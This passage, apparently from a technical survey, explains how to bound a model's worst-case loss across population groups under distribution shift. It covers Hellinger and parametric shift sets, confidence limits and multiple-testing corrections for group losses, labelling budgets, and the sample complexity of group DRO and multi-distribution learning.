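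Hu and colleagues computed group-based worst-case errors for ordinary linear classifiers on eight datasets, with the class labels as groups and a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.5. On *blood*, a dataset about blood donors, the average error was 22.4% and the worst case was 62.3%. On *fourclass*, the average error was slightly higher, at 24.0%, but the worst case was only 36.9%, so the average errors alone did not show that the first classifier was more vulnerable.

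### Splitting Hellinger distance over groups

Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, use a convenient property of Hellinger distance $H$. If every case belongs to exactly one group, then

$$1-H(P,Q)^2=\sum_k\sqrt{p_kq_k}\,\bigl(1-H(P_k,Q_k)^2\bigr).$$

This follows from expanding the square in the definition of the distance, which shows that $1-H(P,Q)^2$ is the integral of the square root of the product of the two densities. This integral measures how much the populations overlap, and it splits into one piece per group. Inside group $k$, the source density is $p_k$ times the density of $P_k$, and the target density is $q_k$ times the density of $Q_k$, so that group's piece is $\sqrt{p_kq_k}$ times the overlap of $P_k$ and $Q_k$.

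In the formula, a single radius covers both changes in the group shares and changes within groups. Moving the shares to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 gives a distance of 0.124. If the data inside group C also shift by a Hellinger distance of 0.30, the total rises only to 0.152, because C is a small part of both populations. If groups overlap, the true distance can be smaller than the formula gives, because the target may look like the source even though its group shares differ.

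In Theorem 1, Kang and colleagues use this identity to turn a search over all target distributions into a search over group shares and within-group distances. The analyst can also impose other requirements on the target, as long as each can be replaced by a group-level requirement that every permitted target satisfies. The new search then still covers every permitted target, so its maximum is a valid bound. The bound may not be sharp, because a group-level requirement can be weaker than the one it replaces.

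### Targets with equal base rates

Theorem 2 applies this to a fairness question. The groups are pairs of an attribute value and a label, such as ill women, and the data inside each group stay the same. Kang and colleagues ask how badly a model could do in a target population that is close to the source and has equal *base rates*, meaning that each label is as common for one value of the attribute as for any other. They choose equal base rates partly because a model can then satisfy two common fairness criteria at once. *Demographic parity* requires equal rates of positive predictions across attribute values, and *equalized odds* requires these rates to be equal among people with the same true label.

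Equal base rates make the attribute and the label independent. Each group share is then a product $q_{s,y}=a_s b_y$, where $a_s$ is the share of people with attribute value $s$ and $b_y$ the share with label $y$. If $E_{s,y}$ is the group's expected loss, the problem becomes

$$\max_{a,b}\ \sum_{s,y}a_s b_y E_{s,y}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,y}\sqrt{p_{s,y}\,a_s b_y}\ \ge\ 1-r^2,$$

where the $a_s$ are non-negative and sum to 1, as do the $b_y$.

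Consider a diagnostic model with these groups:

| Group | Source share | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Men, ill | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Men, healthy | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Women, ill | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Women, healthy | 0.40 | 0.05 |

In the source, 80% of the men and 20% of the women are ill. The model seems to rely on sex to predict illness, and it does worst on ill women and healthy men. Its average error is 0.09. The nearest population with equal base rates has a quarter of its members in each group, and the model's error rate there is 0.15. This population is at a Hellinger distance of 0.227 from the source, so the problem has no solution for a smaller radius. Kang and colleagues point out that their method gives no certificate in such cases. With a radius of 0.30, the bound is 0.179, and in the worst target population about 33% of people are men and about 67% of people are ill.

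The bound is sharp because the programme's solutions correspond exactly to the permitted targets. Every permitted target has shares of the form $a_sb_y$ and satisfies the constraint. Conversely, mixing the unchanged source groups in the proportions given by any solution produces a population with equal base rates inside the radius. The programme's maximum therefore equals the maximum over permitted targets.

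Kang and colleagues also call the programme convex, which would mean that standard software reliably finds the maximum. Their proof shows that the permitted values of $a$ and $b$ form a convex set, but it treats the objective as linear even though it contains the products $a_sb_y$. A solver may therefore stop at a local maximum below the true worst case and return a number that is not a valid bound. When there are two labels, the analyst can easily avoid this problem. The objective is linear in $a$ for a fixed $b$, so the analyst can maximise over $a$ at many closely spaced values of $b$ and take the largest result.

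The researchers checked the bound on six datasets, including ones on income, reoffending and law students, each with two attribute values and two labels. They trained a small neural network on each dataset and generated 30,000 random targets per setting, all with equal base rates. For each target, they drew one number for the attribute shares and another for the label shares, sampled cases from the four groups in the resulting proportions, and measured the network's loss. They report that the bound was usually close to the highest losses at each distance.

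This is good evidence for problems of that size. The targets vary in only two numbers, so 30,000 of them cover the possibilities densely, and if the solver had missed the true maximum by much, some points would probably lie above the curve. With ten attribute values and ten labels, the targets would vary in 18 numbers, and random ones would rarely come near the worst case.

### Limits on skewed shares

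The worst target may be lopsided, for instance with very few men. Kang and colleagues therefore allow an extra limit $\Delta$ on the difference between the shares of any two attribute values. With two values, each share must lie between $0.5-\Delta/2$ and $0.5+\Delta/2$. On the income dataset, the bound became tighter as they lowered $\Delta$.

In the diagnostic example with radius 0.30, a limit of $\Delta=0.2$ forces the target to contain at least 40% men and lowers the bound only slightly, from 0.179 to 0.176. Requiring equal numbers of men and women lowers it to 0.164. The target can still contain many more ill people than the source, so part of the increase in error remains.

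### Shifts in how attributes occur together

Limits on distance let the shares change in any pattern within the limit. When groups are combinations of many attributes, it can be more natural to specify which relationship between the attributes might change. The *parametric robustness sets* of Thams and colleagues do this. As in their test-ordering example, the analyst adds a number $\delta$ to the log-odds of a yes-or-no attribute $W$ given other variables $Z$. $\delta$ can be the same for everyone or vary with $Z$. When the shifting attributes and the variables they depend on define the groups, the group shares change only in particular patterns.

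The source data suffice to estimate the loss after any such shift. The analyst weights each case by the ratio of its attribute's new probability to the old one. But large weights make the estimate noisy, and the estimated loss can have many local maxima as a function of $\delta$. Thams and colleagues therefore use a second-order approximation around the source:

$$L(\delta)\ \approx\ L(0)+\delta^{\top}g+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}G\,\delta .$$

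$g$ and $G$ contain the first and second derivatives of the expected loss at $\delta=0$. Both are averages over the source population, so estimating them requires no weights. For example, when every case gets the same $\delta$, $g$ is the covariance between the loss and the attribute among cases with the same $Z$, averaged over $Z$. If the analyst limits the length of the vector $\delta$, known algorithms can maximise the approximation quickly, even though it may curve upwards in some directions.

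The running example shows how accurate the approximation is. Let the attribute be membership in group C, and let A and B keep their relative sizes.

| Shift in log-odds | Share of C | True error rate | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.086 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 0.280 | 0.124 | 0.112 |
| 6 | 0.955 | 0.289 | 0.326 |

At shifts of 1 and 2, the approximation is below the true error rate, so it is an estimate of the loss rather than a valid bound. At a shift of 6, it is above 0.30, higher than any error rate a change in group shares can produce.

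Thams and colleagues bound the approximation error in terms of how much the second derivatives change between the source and the shifted population. For a shift of 1 in the example, the error is at most 0.005, and adding that to the approximation gives a valid bound of about 0.090. This calculation is possible because the example's group losses determine the loss at every intermediate shift. In a realistic problem, the analyst would need to bound the second derivatives in populations without data, which is much the same difficulty the approximation was meant to avoid.

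### The experiment with generated faces

Thams and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that predicts gender from images of faces. They used synthetic images so that they could generate data under any shift and measure the true accuracy. The shifts changed how attributes such as baldness and lipstick depend on gender and age, through 31 log-odds, and they limited the length of $\delta$ to at most 2. They repeated the search on 100 validation sets, once with the approximation and once with the weighted estimate.

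| Average over 100 searches | Approximation | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the shift | 0.912 | 0.912 |
| Accuracy the method predicted for its worst shift | 0.863 | 0.821 |
| True accuracy under that shift | 0.874 | 0.889 |
| Time per search | 0.01 s | 2.14 s |

The approximation found a more damaging shift than the weighted estimate did in 96% of the searches. The weighted estimate predicted a much larger drop in accuracy than occurred, probably because the search favoured shifts for which noise lowered the estimated accuracy. When Thams and colleagues used the weighted estimate only to evaluate the shifts that the approximation had found, it was about as accurate as the approximation.

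One typical shift raised the probability that an older woman is bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered the probability that a young woman wears lipstick from 92.4% to 86.8%. Changes of this size are easy to judge, which is the method's main advantage over a radius. The shift did more harm than any of 400 random shifts of the same length. Raising the limit from 2 to 8 increased the average drop in accuracy from 3.8 to 23 percentage points.

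None of these figures is an upper bound on the worst-case error. If a search finds a shift with an error rate of 0.126, the worst-case error is at least 0.126, but a better search might find a worse shift. The approximation predicted an error of 0.137 on average, slightly above the true value for the shifts it found. This average is reassuring about the approximation's accuracy, but it guarantees nothing about a single search and doesn't cover shifts that the search missed.

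A valid bound can be computed when there are few parameters. Suppose the analyst limits each log-odds change separately and allows a separate change for each combination of the variables in $Z$. The expected loss is then linear in each conditional probability when the others are fixed, so the maximum occurs where every probability is at one end of its range. For the single attribute in the running example, a limit of 1 in either direction leaves two cases to check, and the sharp bound is 0.086. The 31 log-odds in the face experiment would require checking more than two billion cases.

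## Allowing for sampling error in each group's loss

The calculations so far took the group losses $R_k$ as known. In practice an analyst measures them on a sample, and a small group's measured loss $\hat R_k$ can easily fall well below its true loss. The usual remedy is to compute the bound with an *upper confidence limit* $U_k$ for each group, which the true loss exceeds only with a small chosen probability $\varepsilon$.

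This works for a fixed model and held-out cases, meaning cases not used to train or tune it. A model tends to do better on cases it has already seen, so a model evaluated on its training sample needs a larger allowance.

Suppose 10,000 held-out cases include 7,000 from group A, 2,500 from B and 500 from C, and the model gets 280, 250 and 150 of them wrong. The measured error rates are then 0.04, 0.10 and 0.30, as in the running example.

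### Three upper limits

**Hoeffding's inequality** applies to any independent losses between 0 and $M$. The probability that the average of $n_k$ losses falls short of the true mean by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2n_kt^2/M^2}$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$U_k=\hat R_k+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2n_k}} .$$

**The exact binomial limit**, also called the Clopper–Pearson limit, applies to 0-1 loss. It is the error rate at which a result as good as the observed one would have probability exactly $\varepsilon$. With $e$ errors in $n$ cases, it solves

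$$\sum_{i=0}^{e}\binom{n}{i}U^i(1-U)^{n-i}=\varepsilon .$$

**The empirical Bernstein limit** uses the sample variance $V_k$ of the losses. For losses between 0 and 1, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives it as

$$U_k=\hat R_k+\sqrt{\frac{2V_k\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{n_k}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{3(n_k-1)} .$$

The table uses $\varepsilon=0.05/3$, so all three groups' limits hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. The last row shows group C when the whole sample has only 1,000 cases.

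| Group | Cases | Errors | Hoeffding | Exact binomial | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,000 | 280 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.049 |
| B | 2,500 | 250 | 0.129 | 0.114 | 0.123 |
| C | 500 | 150 | 0.364 | 0.346 | 0.386 |
| C, smaller sample | 50 | 15 | 0.502 | 0.458 | 0.731 |

For 0-1 loss, the exact limit is the best of the three. It can't exceed Hoeffding's limit at the same confidence, because Hoeffding's inequality overstates the probability that the exact limit computes. The gain is largest when errors are rare or very common, as *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) also found. In group A, the exact limit adds 0.005 to the measured rate and Hoeffding's adds 0.017.

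The exact limit isn't available for graded losses, such as the harm from a wrong dose. For these, the empirical Bernstein limit helps if the losses vary little and the group is fairly large. With 500 cases, a mean loss of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, it is 0.336, compared with 0.364 for Hoeffding's limit. In small groups, the last term of the empirical Bernstein limit dominates. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a condition under which this limit is looser than Hoeffding's whatever the variance. At the confidence level used here, the condition holds below about 60 cases. Newer methods, such as *STaR-Bets* (2025), derive limits from betting strategies and are designed to be tighter in small samples.

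Many evaluations use a normal approximation instead, which adds a multiple of the standard error. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated test sets with known true accuracies. At 100 cases, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When a model makes no errors, the estimated standard error is zero, so the approximation adds no margin at all, whereas the exact 95% upper limit on the error rate for no errors in 20 cases is 0.139. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's interval, another approximation, because they consider the exact interval too wide. Their advice is reasonable for error bars, but their simulations average over many true accuracies, and a valid bound has to reach its stated confidence at every one of them.

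All of these limits assume independent cases. If the 500 cases in group C are scans of 100 patients, errors will probably cluster by patient, and the sample will give less information than 500 independent cases would. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for clusters also failed in small samples. If the target population also has one scan per patient, a simple and safe alternative is to draw one scan per patient at random.

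### Making the limits hold together

A share-shift bound combines the limits of several groups. If every $U_k$ is at least $R_k$, then $\sum_k q_kU_k\ge\sum_k q_kR_k$ for any shares, so one set of limits works for every uncertainty set, including one that the analyst chooses after seeing the results. Three separate 95% limits don't ensure a 95% chance that all three hold at once. If the groups' samples are independent, that probability may be only 0.95³, or about 0.86. With twenty groups, it may be only 0.36.

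The *Bonferroni correction* divides the allowed failure probability among the groups. The chance that at least one limit fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, so three limits with $\varepsilon=0.05/3$ hold jointly with at least 95% confidence. The correction adds little to the margin because $\varepsilon$ enters through a logarithm. For group C, Hoeffding's limit rises from 0.355 to 0.364. With 8,000 groups of the same size, the margin would be double what a single group needs. A long list of groups usually loosens the limits more by leaving fewer cases in each group.

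Analysts often want to bound only the worst-group loss, and for that the largest of the separate 95% limits is enough, without any correction. The group with the highest true loss does not depend on the sample, and the largest limit can be too low only if that group's own limit is too low. Omitting the correction lowers the exact bound in the running example from 0.346 to 0.336.

Reporting only the limit for the group with the highest measured loss is a mistake, however, because it can miss the worst group. Suppose the sample also has 20 cases from a group E, whose true error rate is 0.40. In about 19% of samples, E will by chance have a lower measured error rate than C. The analyst will then report C's limit, about 0.34, which is below E's true rate. The nominal 95% limit therefore fails about four times as often as it should. The largest limit over all the groups fails in under 2% of samples,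 because E's limit is high even when its measured rate is low.

Selecting the worst group also tends to inflate its measured loss. If twenty groups of 100 cases each all have a true error rate of 0.10, the highest measured rate will be about 0.16 on average. An ordinary two-sided interval around that figure will often exclude the true rate and suggest a problem that doesn't exist. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) proves that the largest measured difference between groups overstates the largest true difference on average. Overstatement makes an upper bound more conservative, but it could lead developers to give up accuracy to close a gap that is partly noise.

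### Uncertain group shares

If the group shares are known and up to 0.10 of the share can move, the worst target still has shares 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The exact limits on each group's loss raise the bound from 0.094 to 0.107, and Hoeffding's limits raise it to 0.121.

If the analyst estimates the source shares from the same sample, the centre of the uncertainty set is uncertain as well. Kang and colleagues handle this by making the source shares $p_k$ variables in the optimisation, with the constraints

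$$\hat p_k-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{2n}}\ \le\ p_k\ \le\ \hat p_k+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{2n}},\qquad \sum_k p_k=1,$$

where $n$ is the size of the whole sample. They also replace each group's loss with its Hoeffding limit. The maximum then covers every source compatible with the intervals. With $K$ groups there are $2K$ intervals, so the joint confidence is at least $1-2K\varepsilon$.

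For three groups and 95% joint confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 0.05/6. This smaller $\varepsilon$ and the two-sided intervals that Kang and colleagues use throughout together raise the bound from 0.121 to 0.125. Each group's share of the population is uncertain by 0.017, so in the worst case C's share is 0.017 larger and A's is 0.017 smaller. That raises the bound to 0.130, the same as increasing the radius from 0.10 to 0.117.

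Group shares are usually easier to estimate than group losses. When attributes alone define the groups, the shares can be estimated from unlabelled records, and a million of these would reduce the uncertainty to 0.002. In Kang and colleagues' problem, the groups also depend on the label, so unlabelled records aren't enough.

They describe the sample as the training dataset, but Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to losses on cases that helped to fit the model, so a user should substitute held-out cases. A solver can still stop at a local maximum, as in the version with known shares. With two labels, the same search over closely spaced label shares avoids this.

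### Overlapping groups

Groups such as women, people over 65 and women over 65 share members. The Bonferroni correction is still valid for them because it doesn't assume independence. But source shares of overlapping groups don't sum to 1, so a distance limit on the shares must use non-overlapping cells, such as each combination of sex and age band.

The number of groups grows quickly as more attributes are combined. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 20 groups with one attribute, 180 with two and 960 with three. The *meval* toolbox for testing medical imaging models (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) lets the user set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. Sutariya and Petersen also warn against choosing which groups to test after inspecting the results. An analyst who does so should correct for every group that might have been chosen.

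When groups overlap heavily, their sampling errors are strongly correlated and Bonferroni overcorrects. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, estimate the joint error directly with the bootstrap. They draw samples from the held-out data with replacement, record the largest deviation across groups in each sample, and use a high percentile of those maxima as the margin. Very small groups would otherwise dominate the maximum, so the method rescales the deviations by group size and limits the rescaling for groups below a chosen size.

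In a simulated example, Cherian and Candès checked prediction intervals designed to contain the outcome 90% of the time. They bounded the success rate in 1,275 overlapping ranges of the input at once. With 95% confidence, the rate was at least 80.2% in every range of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every range of length 2. The method can handle infinitely many groups, but its guarantee is asymptotic, meaning the confidence approaches 95% as the sample grows. For a group with 50 cases, a corrected exact limit is safer.

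### The price of certifying many rules

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, tries to certify many candidate rules on one sample. Each rule decides when an image classifier should answer and when it should abstain, and the target is an error rate of at most 5% among the answers. Five confidence scores, 21 thresholds and three sample sizes give 315 rules, and Gogulapati computes an exact binomial limit for each with $\varepsilon=0.05/315$.

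With 1,000 labelled images, the best rule based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the predicted probabilities are, accepted 846 images and made 15 errors (1.8%). Its certified limit was 4.0%. On 10,000 test images, it answered 85% of the time with an error rate of 2.05%, about half the limit. More than half of the margin between the measured 1.8% and the 4.0% limit comes from certifying 315 rules together. The same 15 errors would give a limit of about 2.7% for a single rule fixed in advance, and about 3.5% for the 21 thresholds of a single score.

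With 250 images, no rule could be certified at the 5% target for two of the five scores. With this correction, a rule that makes no errors must accept at least 171 images to get a limit below 5%, compared with 59 if only one rule were tested. The correction is probably stricter than necessary, because neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same images and the smaller samples are subsets of the larger ones. Gogulapati's results come from one dataset and one trained model and involve no distribution shift, but the same arithmetic applies to groups. An analyst who certifies three groups at 105 candidate thresholds also has 315 limits, and group C's exact limit would then be 0.378 instead of 0.346.

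### Dividing a labelling budget

In a random sample of 10,000 cases, 70% of the labels go to group A, where the model does best. If the analyst can choose which cases to label, the same number of labels can give a tighter upper bound on the worst-case loss.

*A Complexity Measure for Active Learning in Multi-group Mean Estimation* (Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub, 2026) minimises the largest value of $\sigma_k^2/n_k$, where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the loss in group $k$. This value is proportional to the squared width of the widest confidence interval. The best division of labels makes these values equal across groups, so each group gets labels in proportion to its variance. For 0-1 loss the variance is $R_k(1-R_k)$, which is 0.0384, 0.09 and 0.21 in the example, so group C gets 62% of the labels.

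Equal widths are not the best choice for the share-shift bound, which weights each group's margin by its share $q_k$ of the worst target. The quantity to minimise is roughly $\sum_k q_k\sigma_k/\sqrt{n_k}$, and setting its derivatives equal makes $n_k$ proportional to $(q_k\sigma_k)^{2/3}$. The table gives the exact binomial results for 10,000 labels, assuming known shares and the same measured error rates.

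| Division of labels | A | B | C | Limit for C | Bound when 0.10 of the share can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By group share | 7,000 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.346 | 0.107 |
| By variance | 1,135 | 2,660 | 6,205 | 0.313 | 0.108 |
| For the share-shift bound | 4,098 | 3,037 | 2,865 | 0.319 | 0.104 |

Dividing the labels by variance greatly lowers the limit for C but slightly raises the share-shift bound, because A still makes up 60% of the worst target. The third division does nearly as well for C and gives the lowest share-shift bound. If only the worst-group loss matters, A and B need just enough labels to show that they are not the worst, and C's limit can fall to about 0.310. If a division over-represents any group, the labelled sample no longer reflects the source shares, so those must come from other records.

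The variances are unknown at the start. Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2025), in *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation*, propose choosing the next group to label from upper confidence limits on the variances, updated after every label. But the number of cases in each group then depends on the observed losses, and the three limits above don't allow for this dependence. A simpler approach is to estimate the variances on a small pilot sample, use them to fix the number of cases to label in each group, and compute the limits from new cases only.

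An analyst who replaces the model may not need to label a whole new sample. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the fact that the error rate can change only where the old and new models give different answers. If they disagree on 1% of group C's cases, C's error rate can rise by at most 0.01. When the models disagree so often that this bound is too loose, the analyst can label a sample of the disagreements. In Balachandran's tests, this took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when labelling cases at random. The method's limits remain valid even if the analyst stops labelling as soon as the answer is clear.

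## Bounding the loss of a model trained for its worst group

A developer who finds an error rate of 0.30 in group C will probably train a new model to lower it. If the developer uses the same labelled cases for both training and testing, the confidence limits for a fixed model no longer hold.

### Why choosing a model breaks the bound

Suppose a developer has 50 labelled cases from group C and 1,000 candidate models. Every candidate has a true error rate of 0.30 in C, and the candidates make their mistakes independently. In about 92% of samples, at least one candidate gets 6 or fewer of the 50 cases wrong. The exact 95% upper limit for 6 errors in 50 cases is 0.22, so a developer who picks the candidate with the fewest errors will usually report a limit well below the true rate.

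The Bonferroni correction solves the problem when the list of candidates is finite. Dividing the failure probability by 1,000 raises the limit to 0.38. But a linear classifier has infinitely many settings, so the correction must use some other measure of how flexible the class of models is.

Awasthi, Kale and Pensia (2024), in *Semi-supervised Group DRO*, give an example in which the obvious training method, picking the model whose largest measured group loss is smallest, can fail badly. A linear model predicts a number from $d$ inputs, and the loss is the squared error. The outcome in the first group is a fixed linear function of the inputs, and in the second group it is the negative of that function. The third group follows one of these two rules, but its inputs have a much larger variance, $\sigma^2$. The best linear model has a worst-group loss below 4, however large $\sigma^2$ is. But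 with fewer than $d$ labelled cases from the third group, many models fit those cases perfectly, and the method can pick one whose true loss on that group grows in proportion to $\sigma^2$. In a simulation with 20 inputs, the method came close to the best possible loss only as the number of labelled cases from the third group approached 20.

Testing the trained model on new cases avoids the problem, but doesn't show how many labelled cases training needed or how much worse the model is than the best one available.

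### Training as a game

Group DRO looks for the model in a class $\mathcal H$ with the smallest worst-group loss. The worst-group loss is also the largest loss over all mixtures of the groups, so with $k$ groups the problem is

$$\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^k w_iR_i(h),$$

where the weights $w_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1. This is a game between a learner, who picks the model, and an opponent, who picks the weights. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, play it as follows.

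1. Give each group the weight $1/k$.
2. Find a model $h^t$ whose loss on the weighted mixture is close to the lowest in the class.
3. Measure the loss $r_i^t$ of that model in each group on new cases.
4. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta r_i^t}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for $T$ rounds. The result is a randomised model, which picks one of $h^1,\dots,h^T$ with equal probability.

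If the first model has error rates of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.30 in groups A, B and C, a step size of 1 changes the group weights from one third each to 0.298, 0.316 and 0.386. Errors on C therefore count for more when the next model is trained. The proofs use much smaller step sizes. For a neural network, developers usually replace step 2 with a small adjustment of the network's parameters. The game protects only the listed groups, and training for them can make the model worse for a group missing from the list.

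The reason it works takes two steps. Let OPT be the lowest worst-group loss of any single model in the class. The model that achieves it has a loss of at most OPT in every group, and so in every mixture. Each $h^t$ is nearly the best model for its mixture, so its loss there is at most OPT plus a small error $\varepsilon'$. The second step concerns the opponent. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, gives the standard guarantee for this kind of update. For losses between 0 and 1, the opponent's average result is at most $2\sqrt{\ln k/T}$ worse than if it had put all the weight on the hardest group throughout. Together,

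$$\max_i\frac1T\sum_{t}R_i(h^t)\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_t\sum_i w_i^tR_i(h^t)+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{T}}\ \le\ \mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon'+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{T}} .$$

The left-hand side is the worst-group loss of the randomised model. With ten groups, about 3,700 rounds bring the last term down to 0.05.

### How many labelled cases are enough

The usual measure of a class's flexibility is its *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number $d$ for which some set of $d$ inputs can receive every combination of yes-or-no labels from models in the class. Classifiers that label an input "yes" when a single measurement exceeds a cutoff have VC dimension 1. Moving the cutoff can give one input either label, but no cutoff labels the lower of two inputs "yes" and the higher "no". Linear classifiers with 99 features and an intercept have VC dimension 100.

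*Multi-distribution learning* is the problem of finding a model with a low worst-group loss when the learner can draw labelled cases from each group. Zhang and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{d+k}{\varepsilon^2}$$

labelled cases in total are enough for a worst-group loss within $\varepsilon$ of OPT, with high probability. No method can do better by more than logarithmic factors. Peng independently reached almost the same figure, but with an algorithm that takes exponentially long to run.

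The table compares this result with earlier ones for $d=100$, $k=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Labelled cases | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Measure every model accurately in every group | $dk/\varepsilon^2$ | 400,000 |
| Play the game with new training cases each round | $d/\varepsilon^4+k/\varepsilon^2$ | about 16 million |
| Reduce the class to a finite list, then play the game | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2+dk/\varepsilon$ | 64,000 |
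| Play the game and reuse earlier training cases | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ | 44,000 |

A single group would need 40,000 cases, so the other nine add only a tenth to that number. These figures show how the number of cases grows, but they are far too low to use as a labelling budget. With its published constants and a failure probability of 5%, the algorithm would draw about 25 trillion labelled cases in its first round.

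### Why the costs add up instead of multiplying

Suppose the learner has $n_i$ cases from group $i$ and uses them to estimate a model's loss on a mixture with weights $w_i$. The variance of the estimate is at most the largest value of $w_i/n_i$. To be safe, the estimate has to be accurate for all models and all mixtures at once. Up to logarithmic factors in the exponents, a class with VC dimension $d$ behaves like a list of $e^d$ models, and a list of $e^k$ mixtures approximates all the others. The probability that any estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most roughly

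$$\exp\Bigl(d+k-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\min_i\frac{n_i}{w_i}\Bigr).$$

This is small once each $n_i$ is a few times $w_i(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$. The weights sum to 1, so the whole sample needs about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ cases.

But the weights change from round to round. If each group in turn took nearly all the weight, each would need a full-sized sample, and the total would be $k$ times larger. Much of the proof by Zhang and colleagues is devoted to showing that this can't happen. The weights move slowly, so a group needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to go from a weight of 1/8 to 1/4. At most eight groups can have a weight of 1/8 or more at once, and the game lasts only about $\ln k/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. Only a few groups can therefore ever reach 1/4, and a finer version of the argument covers smaller weights. The algorithm keeps all its earlier training cases and draws more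 only when some group's weight has doubled. Measuring the group losses in step 3 takes roughly another $k$ cases per round, or $k/\varepsilon^2$ over the whole game.

### Sampling on demand and randomised models

The figure of 44,000 assumes that the learner can ask for more cases from whichever group turns out to be hard. Someone who fixes the number of cases per group in advance needs enough from every group in case it is the hard one, which brings back the factor $k$. Many developers have only a fixed dataset. If C is the hard group and needs 40,000 cases, a random sample in which C makes up 5% would have to contain 800,000 cases.

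The guarantee also covers only the randomised model's average error over its random choices. An average error rate of 0.20 in group C could mean that half the models have a rate of 0.05 there and the other half 0.35. A hospital that draws one model and keeps it could get one with the higher rate. A majority vote of the $T$ models always gives the same answer to the same case, but its error rate can be up to twice the average, because the vote can be wrong whenever at least half the models are wrong.

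Returning a single model from the class is called *proper learning*. For $\varepsilon$ below 0.01, Zhang and colleagues construct problems in which every proper method needs on the order of $dk/\varepsilon^2$ cases, so achieving the additive sample size depends on randomising or combining models. Their theorem is informative only about how this number grows, since with $d=100$, $k=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.005$ it proves a minimum of just 167 cases. Converting the randomised models into deterministic ones is also computationally hard, according to a proof cited in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026).

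### When fewer cases are enough

Halving $\varepsilon$ in these results quadruples the number of cases needed. If some model in the class makes no errors in any group, the number falls to about $(d+k)/\varepsilon$, or 2,200 cases in the example, and halving $\varepsilon$ only doubles it. Real labels contain mistakes, however, and Hanashiro and colleagues asked whether this smaller number is still enough under *bounded label noise*. This assumption means that one model in the class gives the more likely label for every input in every group, and that the chance of the recorded label differing from the more likely one is always below a fixed limit less than one half. With a single group, about $d/\varepsilon$ cases are still enough under this assumption.

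With several groups, they are not. Up to constants, every method needs at least

$$\frac d\varepsilon+k\min\Bigl(\frac1{\varepsilon^2},\frac d\varepsilon\Bigr)$$

cases, even if the noise rate is known to be exactly 1/4 and the learner may return a different model for each group. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, this is 6,000 instead of the hoped-for 2,200. For $\varepsilon=0.005$, it is 220,000 instead of 22,000, which is no better than learning each group separately.

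The need for extra data comes from testing. Anyone who can learn a good model for a group can use it to check, with few more cases, whether another model is good there. That check must distinguish an error rate of 0.25 from one of $0.25+\varepsilon$, which takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases if done by counting errors. In the hard example, most cases share one common input, and the rest are spread over $d^2$ rare ones. Either a quarter of the labels are 1 for every input, or three quarters are 1 for $d$ of the rare inputs. A sample of $d/\varepsilon$ cases contains only about two of each rare input, so finding those $d$ inputs is hard too.

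Hanashiro and colleagues also give an algorithm that nearly matches this limit. It trains a model on an equal mixture of the groups, tests it on each group, sets aside those where it does well and repeats with the rest. If the average excess loss is at most $\varepsilon'$, at most half the groups can have an excess of $2\varepsilon'$ or more, so ten groups take at most four rounds. Matching the lowest possible error rate in each group when those rates are unknown is a stricter goal, and it raises the minimum number of cases by a further $k\sqrt d/\varepsilon$, or 2,000 in the example with $\varepsilon=0.05$.

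Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, study a version of the problem that suits a fixed dataset. The learner has one random sample of $n$ cases, the groups may overlap, and a single predictor has to do nearly as well in each group as the best of $N$ models for that group. If group $g$ has share $p_g$ and there are $k$ groups, the excess loss in $g$ is at most of the order

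$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(Nk)}{np_g}}\quad\text{in general, and}\quad\frac{\ln(Nk)}{np_g}\quad\text{under their condition.}$$

With 10,000 cases, 1,000 models and groups A, B and C, these two expressions equal 0.127 and 0.016 for group C, and 0.034 and 0.001 for group A. Including constants would increase all four values.

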